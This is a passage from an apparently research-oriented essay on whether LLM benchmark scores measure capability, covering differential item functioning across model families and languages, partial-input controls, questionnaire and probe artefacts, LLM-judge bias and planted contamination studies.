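In all three cases, a correlation of 0.80 between splits shows that noise is limited and that both splits rank models by largely the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is. In the third case, a split of the mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.70 even with a reading benchmark in another format, so most of the agreement has nothing to do with mathematics. Kearns makes a similar point about real benchmarks. If one mathematics benchmark predicts another no better than it predicts a geography quiz, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability, even though the models can clearly solve mathematical problems.

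The third case also shows how a general factor can hide a small but real difference between concepts. Sharing a trait raises the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.75, which is easy to overlook. If we could remove the general factor completely, the correlation would be 0 for splits with nothing in common and 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, for splits that share a trait. Desai and colleagues might therefore have found some distinction between reasoning and knowledge after removing the general factor.

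The correlations also depend on which models are tested. If we keep only models that are fairly close in general ability, so that the general influence has a quarter of its former variance, the correlation in the third case falls from 0.80 to 0.58 between splits of the same benchmark, and from 0.70 to 0.37 between unrelated benchmarks. A developer can raise both again by adding a few very weak models to the sample. Desai and colleagues tested models with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters, which probably contributed to the close agreement among their capability benchmarks. Their main results held when they analysed the older and newer models separately, but each half still contained both small and large models.

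A defender of the benchmarks can reply that a real general ability would produce these correlations. Perhaps larger models do better on mathematics, law and reading because training on more data with more parameters makes them better at learning and reasoning. Size would then be a cause of the ability, much as schooling is a cause of children's skill at arithmetic, and removing the effect of size would remove part of what the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

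I find no result in these studies that refutes this reply.

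## Whether single items behave alike across model families and languages

If one general ability explained why benchmark scores correlate, equally able models would have about the same chance of solving any given item, whoever developed them. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check this for each item and flag those that are easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The groups can be model families, such as Qwen and Llama, or the same models answering in different languages.

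### How a DIF test works

The evaluator first matches the models on ability, because a gap in raw success rates may only mean that one group contains more strong models. Suppose 36 of 50 models from family P solve an item, compared with 24 of 50 from family Q. Among the strong models, 32 of 40 from P and 8 of 10 from Q solve it, which is 80% of each. Among the weak models, 4 of 10 from P and 16 of 40 from Q solve it, which is 40% of each. Models of equal ability succeed at the same rate in both families, so the item shows no differential item functioning (DIF).

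The next step is to compare the families within each ability band and combine the results. A common method, named after Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, estimates one odds ratio for all the bands:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}$$

In band $k$, $A_k$ models from P answer the item correctly and $B_k$ answer it incorrectly. The corresponding counts for Q are $C_k$ and $D_k$, and $N_k$ is the total number of models in the band. A ratio of 1, as in the example, means no DIF, and a higher ratio means the item favours P. Evaluators can also fit an IRT model to each group and compare the item's estimated difficulty between groups.

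Both methods need a measure of ability that doesn't favour either group. The total score may favour one, because it includes the items being tested. The evaluator therefore chooses anchor items, which are assumed to be equally hard for both groups at equal ability, and measures ability with those alone. In an IRT analysis, the anchors also put the two groups' difficulty estimates on the same scale. Each set of estimates has an arbitrary zero point, so the evaluator has to shift one set until the anchors line up before comparing the other items.

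If some of the anchors show DIF themselves, the evaluator removes them, measures ability again with the remaining anchors and retests every item. Psychometricians call this purification and repeat it until the list of flagged items stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

### How opposite effects cancel

The table gives invented success rates on four items for typical models from two families.

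| Item | Family P | Family Q | P's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Average | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 |

On a benchmark with 100 items like each of these, both families would average 57.5%. They would also tie on any split that keeps the same mix, such as old and new items, if both sets contain these kinds of items in equal proportions. The scores would look invariant even though no item is equally easy for both families. The tie depends on the mix. Doubling the number of items like item 1 would put P ahead by 62% to 56%, and removing them would put Q ahead by 60% to 50%.

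A DIF test that matches models on the total score will treat the families as equally able and find DIF in all four items. If the evaluator then removes item 1 from the anchors because it deviates most, Q is ahead by 10 points on each remaining item, and the second round indicates that Q is the more able family and that only item 1 shows DIF. Both accounts fit the data, an ambiguity that Robitzsch and Lüdtke raised against partial invariance. Purification resolves it by treating the gap on most items as the difference in ability.

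### Near ties between model families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such effects change the ranking of real models. They used right-or-wrong records for 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out which of two nouns fits a gap). They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

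Their model of the answers has a separate term for DIF:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{im}=1)}{1-P(Y_{im}=1)}=\eta_{im}+b_i+\delta_{i,f(m)}$$

Here $\eta_{im}$ is the contribution of model $m$'s ability on item $i$, $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\delta_{i,f(m)}$ is the extra advantage of the model's family on that item. The gap between the most and least favoured families measures the item's DIF. Each model's ability is a profile of 8 to 128 numbers, depending on the benchmark, rather than a single number. Zheng and Yang estimated these profiles without using the family labels.

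To avoid choosing and testing items with the same models, they divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using the models from one half, they grouped the items by subject and difficulty and, after three rounds of purification, kept the 50% of items in each group with the least DIF. They weighted the kept items so that every group counted as much as before, scored the models from the other half on them, and then swapped the halves. As a control, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each group.

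The table shows the results for near-tied pairs, which are pairs of models from different owners and families whose full scores differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Kendall's tau, full and low-DIF rankings | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
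| BBH | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall order held, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. Near ties were much less stable. On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many near-tied pairs as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF half agreed with the full benchmark about which of two near-tied models was better barely more than half the time.

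Some larger gaps also reversed. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF items and 4.5% on random ones. A developer who reports a lead of two or three points over a rival from another family can't assume that the lead would hold on a different set of items.

WinoGrande is different partly because it is short. At an accuracy of 75%, a score on its 1,267 items has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the order of two nearly tied models is mostly luck, and scoring them on a random half of the items reverses it in a third of cases. But its items do favour particular families. When Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in the two halves of owners, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.47, within the range of 0.31 to 0.59 for the five benchmarks. Perhaps the effects cancel, as in the invented example, or are too small to matter beside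 the noise.

No model family gained from the low-DIF items on every benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on the low-DIF items of MMLU than on the full benchmark, but 0.5 points lower on those of HellaSwag. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each family therefore can't correct a leaderboard for DIF.

The result also held in most of the checks. It appeared on the same four benchmarks when Zheng and Yang left out one model family at a time or changed how they picked models. When they also matched the random subsets on how sharply the items separate strong from weak models, the excess was still 14 to 24 points.

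### Items that shift in translation

With a translated benchmark, the same models answer every version of an item, as in a format experiment. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, with 400 questions in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted a Rasch model to the responses in each language, used anchor items to align its scale with the English one, and checked which of the other items were harder or easier than in English.

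On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English. The average size of the shift on MGSM was 1.14 logits, enough to move an item's success rate from 50% to 76% or 24%. Chance errors in the estimates make this average somewhat too large, because it ignores the direction of each shift. Swahili raises the MMLU average considerably, with 69% of items shifted, compared with an average of 24% across the other five languages.

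Dhar and colleagues show that items shift by different amounts. They conclude that the instability comes from specific items rather than whole languages, so developers could retranslate or remove those items. However, their test could not have found a language-wide effect, because lining up the anchors removes any shift that affects a whole language equally.

The difficulty order of science items was more consistent across languages than that of other items, and Dhar and colleagues recommend treating science subjects as more stable. But their DIF test flagged 45% of items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the highest share of any subject group, and only 24% in the humanities. One possible reason is that the STEM questions are harder for these models. Difficulty estimates are most precise for items that about half the models solve, so the test can detect smaller shifts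 for those items, and a larger share of flagged items doesn't necessarily mean that more items changed.

Items can change in difficulty between languages without much effect on how models rank. Dhar and colleagues picked half the MGSM items using results in one language, then ranked models in another language by those items alone. This ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from all 250 items, about the same as for a random half. A developer who checked only this correlation would not have noticed that so many items had changed in difficulty.

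### Anchors that pass the test in advance

Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, so they selected anchors by the same stability they wanted to test. This raises the headline percentages, because the steadiest items are left out of the test. On MGSM, 63 items became anchors, and the 48.3% refers to the other 187. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all 250 items did.

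A stable rank doesn't guarantee that an item kept its difficulty. If a translator's clumsy wording makes seven out of ten items 1 logit harder and the other three are translated perfectly, the seven keep their order among themselves. Their ranks therefore change less on average, and they are likely to become the anchors. An evaluator who uses these anchors to align the language scales will attribute the 1-logit shift to lower ability in that language and flag the three good translations as 1 logit too easy. Purification would make this worse by removing any good translations from the anchors.

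The same difficulty arises in safety testing. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) chose as anchors the 40 prompts with the least DIF across ten languages. They call this a heuristic, and they let the anchors' DIF differ slightly from zero instead of fixing it there. Bilingual reviewers could avoid the circularity by choosing anchors before anyone has seen the models' answers, though they may misjudge what makes an item hard for a model.

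Zheng and Yang also selected items for low DIF, but their conclusion depends less on the selection being right. They claim only that the order of near-tied models changes when the low-DIF items replace the full set, not that those items are a better test.

### A fault in the item or a second ability

An item can be easier for one model family because it requires a second ability that the family has more of. Suppose the log-odds that model $m$ solves item $j$ are $\theta_m + w_j\varphi_m - \beta_j$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's main ability, $\varphi_m$ is its second ability, $w_j$ is how much the item depends on the second ability, and $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty. If the evaluator matches two families on $\theta$ alone, the item will show differential item functioning (DIF) equal to $w_j$ times the difference between their averages on $\varphi$. If the benchmark is meant to measure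 $\varphi$ too, as a mathematics test is meant to cover algebra, this DIF is not a flaw in the item.

Zheng and Yang's ability profiles are meant to account for this, since a family's strength in algebra should show up in its profile. But the results depend on how they estimate the profiles. The table compares their main method with a second one that fits the profiles directly to the right-or-wrong answers. The last column applies the main method to near-tied models from the same family.

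| Benchmark | Excess reversals between families, main method | Same, second method | Excess reversals within families, main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +28.6 | +23.1 | +10.5 |
| BBH | +16.9 | +7.5 | +10.2 |
| MMLU | +24.4 | +9.2 | +10.3 |
| HellaSwag | +19.5 | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

The second method reduces the excess on MMLU by more than half. About 10 points of the excess appear even between models of the same family, where a family advantage can't be the cause. The low-DIF items probably require a somewhat different mix of abilities from the rest, as the objection implies. Still, on the four benchmarks the excess is 7 to 18 points larger between families than within them, and a general change in the mix of abilities doesn't easily explain that difference.

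Zheng and Yang then tried to replace low-DIF items with others that had nearly the same ability profile. On MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, close matches existed for less than 1% of the benchmark (by weight), so the comparison was inconclusive. They also had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls. None of the ten features labeled, such as negation or spatial reasoning, was reliably more common in either group. This doesn't rule out a second ability, because the features were broad and no human expert checked the labels.

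More elaborate profiles would not necessarily help. If every Qwen model had trained on the same leaked questions, a flexible enough profile would include performance on those questions as a dimension. The DIF would then disappear from the results even though contamination had caused it.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested for one specific second ability by fitting a statistical model with separate abilities for MMLU's STEM and non-STEM questions to the answers of 1,000 openly available models. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Separate abilities predicted hidden answers better than a single ability did, by more than chance can explain, but they raised the probability assigned to each observed answer by only about 0.03% on average. Paquin and Jain interpret this very small second ability as reasoning in contrast to recall, though they concede that the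 boundary is imperfect, since college biology counts as STEM and formal logic does not.

This second ability varies too little to explain the DIF that Paquin and Jain found between families. They sorted models into ten ability bands and compared three families with Llama using the Mantel–Haenszel method. They found moderate or large DIF in 42.9% of items for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In the usual classification, moderate DIF starts at about 0.43 logits. The gap between a model's STEM and non-STEM abilities has a standard deviation of 0.19 across the models, so two families' gaps would have to differ by more than two standard deviations to produce moderate DIF on an item of ordinary discrimination. Narrower abilities, such as knowledge of a particular subject, could still be responsible.

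In some cases the second influence is clearly not an ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH items. They extended Rasch's model by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{mi}=1)}{1-P(Y_{mi}=1)}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert$$

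Here $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. For a given general ability, a model is more likely to solve an item the closer its position $z_m$ is to the item's position $w_i$. If one general ability explained the responses, the map would have no systematic pattern. But items from the same task often clustered by their correct answer.

The clearest case is Web of Lies, a set of 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth. One model solved all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No", and another did the opposite. The records show only whether each answer was correct, but each model almost certainly gave the same answer every time. Their total scores of 49% and 51% make them look equally good at the task, but neither shows any sign of being able to do it.

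Luo and colleagues then estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. A version of Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered almost the same number of items correctly, 3,253 and 3,239. Removing the estimated contribution of the answer key dropped Phi from rank 396 to 814 and raised DeepSeek from 344 to 97. The two models also disagree on 2,158 items, where exactly one of them is right. This is weaker evidence of a difference between them than it seems, because two models that each solved 56% of equally hard items independently would disagree on about 2,830.

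The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ran 17 models on items from four benchmarks and scored each model both by the option's letter and by its full text. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after they adjusted the letter scores for each model's answer tendencies. If scoring by text is the better measure, the adjustment removed some ability along with the bias.

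Answer tendencies don't explain everything on the map. In another test, with 100 of the models, adding the map improved predictions of hidden answers even after the analysis allowed for each model's tendencies in every task. The remaining pattern could come from real differences in ability or from unidentified artefacts. Luo and colleagues could recognise the Yes/No pattern because they compared the map with the answer key, which is evidence from outside the statistical model.

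### Too few models, or too many relatives

Item-level tests need many independent test-takers. Zheng and Yang cite *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) as warning that conventional IRT estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a normal distribution. By a rough calculation, if half of $n$ equally able models solve an item, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$ logits. With nine models in each of two families, the difference between the families' estimates has a standard error of 0.94 logits, so an evaluator would miss most DIF of the size that Dhar and colleagues report. With 500 models in each family, the standard error falls to 0.13.

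Even 100 AI models may be too few to fit the more complex IRT models. Dhar and colleagues estimated each item's discrimination from the same answers with two standard fitting methods, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.13. They attribute this to one method pulling the estimates towards its starting assumptions, and they used the other method. The two methods' difficulty estimates for Rasch's model correlated at 0.93. This is a good reason to prefer Rasch's simpler model in small samples, even if its assumption that all items discriminate equally is false.

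Large samples of models can include duplicates and close relatives. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of base family and size. When they estimated item difficulties from two random halves of the sample, the estimates correlated at 0.99, but each half contained close relatives of models in the other. The correlation was 0.83 between estimates from 99 older models and estimates from 606 recent ones. The small number of older models explains only part of this drop.

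Related models also weaken Zheng and Yang's division by owner. Two owners can upload different adaptations of the same Llama model, and one may end up in each half. An item effect that replicates across owners could therefore come from a few widely used base models rather than from something common to a whole family. Dividing the sample by base model would test this but leave far fewer independent cases. A current frontier family may have only two or three models on a leaderboard, which is too few for any statistical method to reliably separate the family's DIF from the peculiarities of its individual models.

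## Cases in which the artefact behind stable scores was identified

For most benchmarks, nobody knows whether a shared artefact contributes to the scores, so these benchmarks can't show whether a split would have revealed it. In a few studies, researchers planted an artefact, isolated it by withholding part of each item, or measured its size. These studies are the most direct tests of whether stable scores are evidence of capability. If scores stay the same across a split while a known artefact is raising them, that kind of split cannot rule the artefact out.

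### Answering with part of the item missing

In a partial-input control, researchers withhold the part of each item that the construct depends on, such as the passage in a reading test. A model that still does well must be getting its answers from something other than the withheld part.

The method became prominent in research on natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It performed well, even though the task should require reading both sentences, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the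 hypothesis that contradicts it uses the word "not". For hypotheses that the premise leaves open, workers often added a purpose, such as providing for her family. *HypoNLI* (2020) credits Poliak and colleagues (2018) with the term "hypothesis-only bias".

Randomly splitting such a dataset would not reveal the clues, because the same writing habits occur in both halves. The classifier depended on this, since it learned the clues from one part of the data and applied them to another.

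Changing who writes the items doesn't always expose an artefact. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models contain clues to the correct label. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on human-written ones. A developer who compared scores on items from two language models could therefore find them stable because both sets contain much the same clues.

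### Video questions without the video

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) applied partial-input controls to six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about videos. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on the complete items and on the same items without the video. They also tested it with the video but with the answer options shuffled, or labelled with numbers instead of letters.

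| Benchmark | Chance | No video | Complete item | Options shuffled | Options numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.2% |

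Shuffling or renumbering the options never changed a score by more than 1.3 points. Piercy and colleagues do not call the scores robust, because only 9 of their 18 confidence intervals lay within the two-point margin they had set in advance. Without the video, the model still scored 6 to 28 points above chance. Shuffling could not reveal this because it leaves the content of the options unchanged, so a developer who ran only the shuffling and renumbering checks might call the scores robust.

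Some of the clues are simple enough to exploit without an AI model. Piercy and colleagues tried five fixed rules, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark scored 3 to 10 points above chance. The rest of the model's success without video could come from general knowledge, subtler clues or memorised items, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

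A model may be able to answer some questions either from clues or by watching the video, so its score without video can overstate the points it gains from clues. For a rough estimate, we can reuse the formula for a score with a shared cue, $p+(1-p)q$, where $p$ is now the share of items the model solves by watching and $q$ is its no-video rate. The scores on EgoSchema and Perception Test are 80.6% and 82.6%. The usual correction for guessing lowers them to 76% and 75%, while using the no-video rates gives 63% and 72%. This assumes that the items the model can't solve by watching are as easy to guess as the others, but it shows how two benchmarks with nearly equal scores could require quite different amounts of video understanding.

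Piercy and colleagues also tested AI agents that search a video in several steps. The agents saw the answer options only after searching, when they had to answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the normal multiple-choice score, so the agents evidently didn't need the options to guide their search. However, they still saw the options before choosing one, so the artefact remained in this stable comparison too.

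Removing the options altogether had a much larger effect. Gemini's score on EgoSchema fell from 80.6% to 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which language model judged the answers. Clues in the options probably explain only part of the drop, because the score also depends on how strictly the judge marks. Across all the benchmarks and methods, the average gap between the formats ranged from 13 to 42 points, depending on how good an answer had to be to count as correct.

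### Questionnaires that reveal what they measure

Psychologists measure values and personality by asking people how well statements describe them, and some researchers give the same questionnaires to language models. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on long and short questionnaires about values and about personality. The long and short versions gave similar rankings of each model's values and traits, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77.

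The models also gave consistent answers to items about the same value or trait. On the long values questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variance in the answers, compared with 23% expected by chance. On the personality questionnaire, the trait explained 49%, compared with 9% by chance. Earlier researchers had read such consistency as a sign of stable dispositions.

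Song and colleagues then calculated the probability that each model would generate each of 520 possible replies to real questions and requests for advice. Ratings from 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values or traits. The resulting rankings correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31 on average, and replies linked to the same value or trait had probabilities no more alike than those of replies grouped at random.

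One possible explanation is that the replies are a poor measure. When Song and colleagues analysed people's own ratings of the replies, the values explained only 8% of the variance, though this was well above the 2% expected by chance. So the replies contain information about values, but we shouldn't expect them to give results as consistent as a questionnaire's. Longer replies are also less probable because they contain more words, but the disagreement with the questionnaires remained after an adjustment for length.

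The other explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. For example, an item about having "a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness. Song and colleagues asked the models whether each item measured a given value or trait. The models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, were between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the replies.

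To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the variance explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and the drop occurred in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, but the drop occurred in only five models and could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

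The models' recognition of the wording therefore probably explains part of the consistency on the personality questionnaire, but the evidence for values is only suggestive. The rewritten items may also be worse measures, since a talkative person does not necessarily keep talking longer than everyone else. Comparing the long and short questionnaires could not have revealed the problem, because both use wording that the models recognise.

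### A probe that depends on its prompt

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple rule for inferring some property from these numbers, such as whether the model is responding to a test. To build one, researchers can average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over ordinary prompts, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a new text by how far its activations lie along that direction. Some researchers use the accuracy of such a probe to measure how aware a model is of being tested.

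A probe trained to separate two sets of items will use anything that separates them (Braun, 2026, *Excess Separability*). In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined how much a probe depends on the wording that presents a task as an evaluation or as ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each presentation and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task itself identical.

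Noël compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built with the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the items, had a similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of framings, the similarity was only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Splitting only the items would show almost perfect agreement, because every item in both halves carries the same announcement.

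The choice of framing can reverse the correlation between probe score and model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, this correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and Noël could reproduce either sign by changing only the framing. One unusual model can easily distort a correlation across four models, but Noël found both signs again in two other model families.

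The texts used to score the probes contained a second artefact. Those labelled as tests were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). A probe could therefore score well by detecting the multiple-choice format. To see how high a meaningless probe could score, Noël built directions from randomly flipped labels. These directions had average scores of 70% to 116% of the values published for the same four models.

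Known artefacts of this type are difficult to remove. Braun developed a correction for surface differences between two sets of items and used it to look for contamination. One result appeared significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

### One judge for every item

Suppose a language model marks all the answers on a benchmark and prefers the style of one of the models being tested. As with the cue, adding items doesn't remove this error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why with a statistical model of the marks, which we can simplify to

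$$X_{mij}=a_m+b_{ij}+p_{mj}+e_{mij}$$

Here $X_{mij}$ is the mark that judge $j$ gives model $m$ on item $i$. The term $a_m$ is the model's general quality, $b_{ij}$ is how generously the judge marks that item for all models, $p_{mj}$ is the judge's preference for the model, and $e_{mij}$ is everything specific to this model's answer on this item, including chance.

Now average over $K$ items and subtract the result for model $n$ from the result for model $m$:

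$$\bar X_{mj}-\bar X_{nj}=(a_m-a_n)+(p_{mj}-p_{nj})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_{mij}-e_{nij})$$

The judge's general generosity cancels, and the last term shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. But the judge's preference is the same on every item, so its average doesn't shrink. If $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the models' quality and $\sigma_p^2$ that of the preferences, reliability with a single judge can never exceed

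$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_p^2}$$

Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 marks on a 0–5 scale. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.60 across nine judges. The table shows how closely two sets of MT-Bench scores should correlate if they come from different items, based on Anand's estimates.

| Items in each set | Same judge marks both sets | A different judge marks each set |
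|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With 300 items in each half, a developer who used one judge would find a correlation of 0.97 between the halves and might regard the ranking as nearly exact. Another judge's ranking would correlate with it at only 0.58. Three of the nine judges were a model Anand chose for being weak, an old model, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Without these three, the limit on the correlation between judges rises to 0.80, still well below the correlation between large item sets marked by one judge.

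Adding judges averages out preferences that differ between them. But if all the judges favour long answers, the calculation counts that preference as part of the models' quality, and adding more items or judges will not reveal it. In a separate test with five openly available judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family. Judges from one family may therefore agree partly because they share preferences.

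Anand also had judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving a mark. The judges' individual preferences then almost disappeared, and the limit rose to 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If a developer always shows the new model's answer first, every split of the items will contain the same advantage, and only reversing the order will reveal it.

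### Contamination that researchers planted

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded test items. The models matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This suggests that removing exact copies of test items from the training data isn't enough to prevent contamination.

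Checking whether scores fall on paraphrased items may also fail to detect contamination. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed published answers from versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained on known test material. The answers covered original items, paraphrases of them, and newly generated items of the same kind. To adjust the score gaps between these sets for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the gap of an uncontaminated model.

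Models trained on the original test items scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, as expected if they had memorised the wording. The eight models trained on paraphrases scored 9.1 points lower on the originals, and the check flagged none of them. Newly generated items revealed the problem: these eight models scored 33.4 points lower on them than on the paraphrases.

A gap between scores on originals and paraphrases doesn't prove contamination. On HellaSwag, uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on the paraphrases because rewording the wrong endings had made the items harder for every model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original. Memorising the original cannot explain this, so some of the differences between versions must come from sensitivity to wording.

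In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaked items also raise scores on items that did not leak. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Some duplicates were exact copies, while others changed the wording or story but kept the underlying problem. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and MBPP contains short programming problems.

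| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Before training | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
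| MBPP, reworked | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the items raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. Even an evaluator who knew exactly which items had leaked would find less than a point of difference between the halves, and might conclude that the leak had no effect. The same comparison would have revealed the leak for exact copies of MBPP items, where the duplicated half gained 17 points and the other half only 2. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of that benchmark.

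Whether the gain on MuSR is an artefact depends on what Olmo learned. The duplicates came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and solutions from better teacher models produced larger gains. Olmo may therefore have learned a method that solves such stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because the score did not rise on the related benchmark, another set of detective stories. But Olmo scored only 28% on that benchmark, where random guessing gives about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, the reworked duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark by 12 points, which looks more like a general gain in programming ability.

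Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of variants, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four variants of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without the variants. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the model trained without variants got worse. The proportion is an estimate based on how often variants of MBPP items occur in Olmo's training data, and the researchers found no variants of MuSR items in that data.

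### Where to expect the same artefacts

The result about judges applies most widely, because it follows from the arithmetic of averaging and holds wherever a single judge marks every answer, but the size of the error varies. When Anand gave the judges MT-Bench's own marking instructions and reference answers instead of a generic scale, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

Clues in answer options are likely wherever people or language models invent the wrong answers, but their strength varies. Without the video, Gemini kept 45% of its advantage over chance on EgoSchema but only 12% on Perception Test. A programming benchmark that runs the model's code has no answer options and so can't contain these clues, although it can have other faults.

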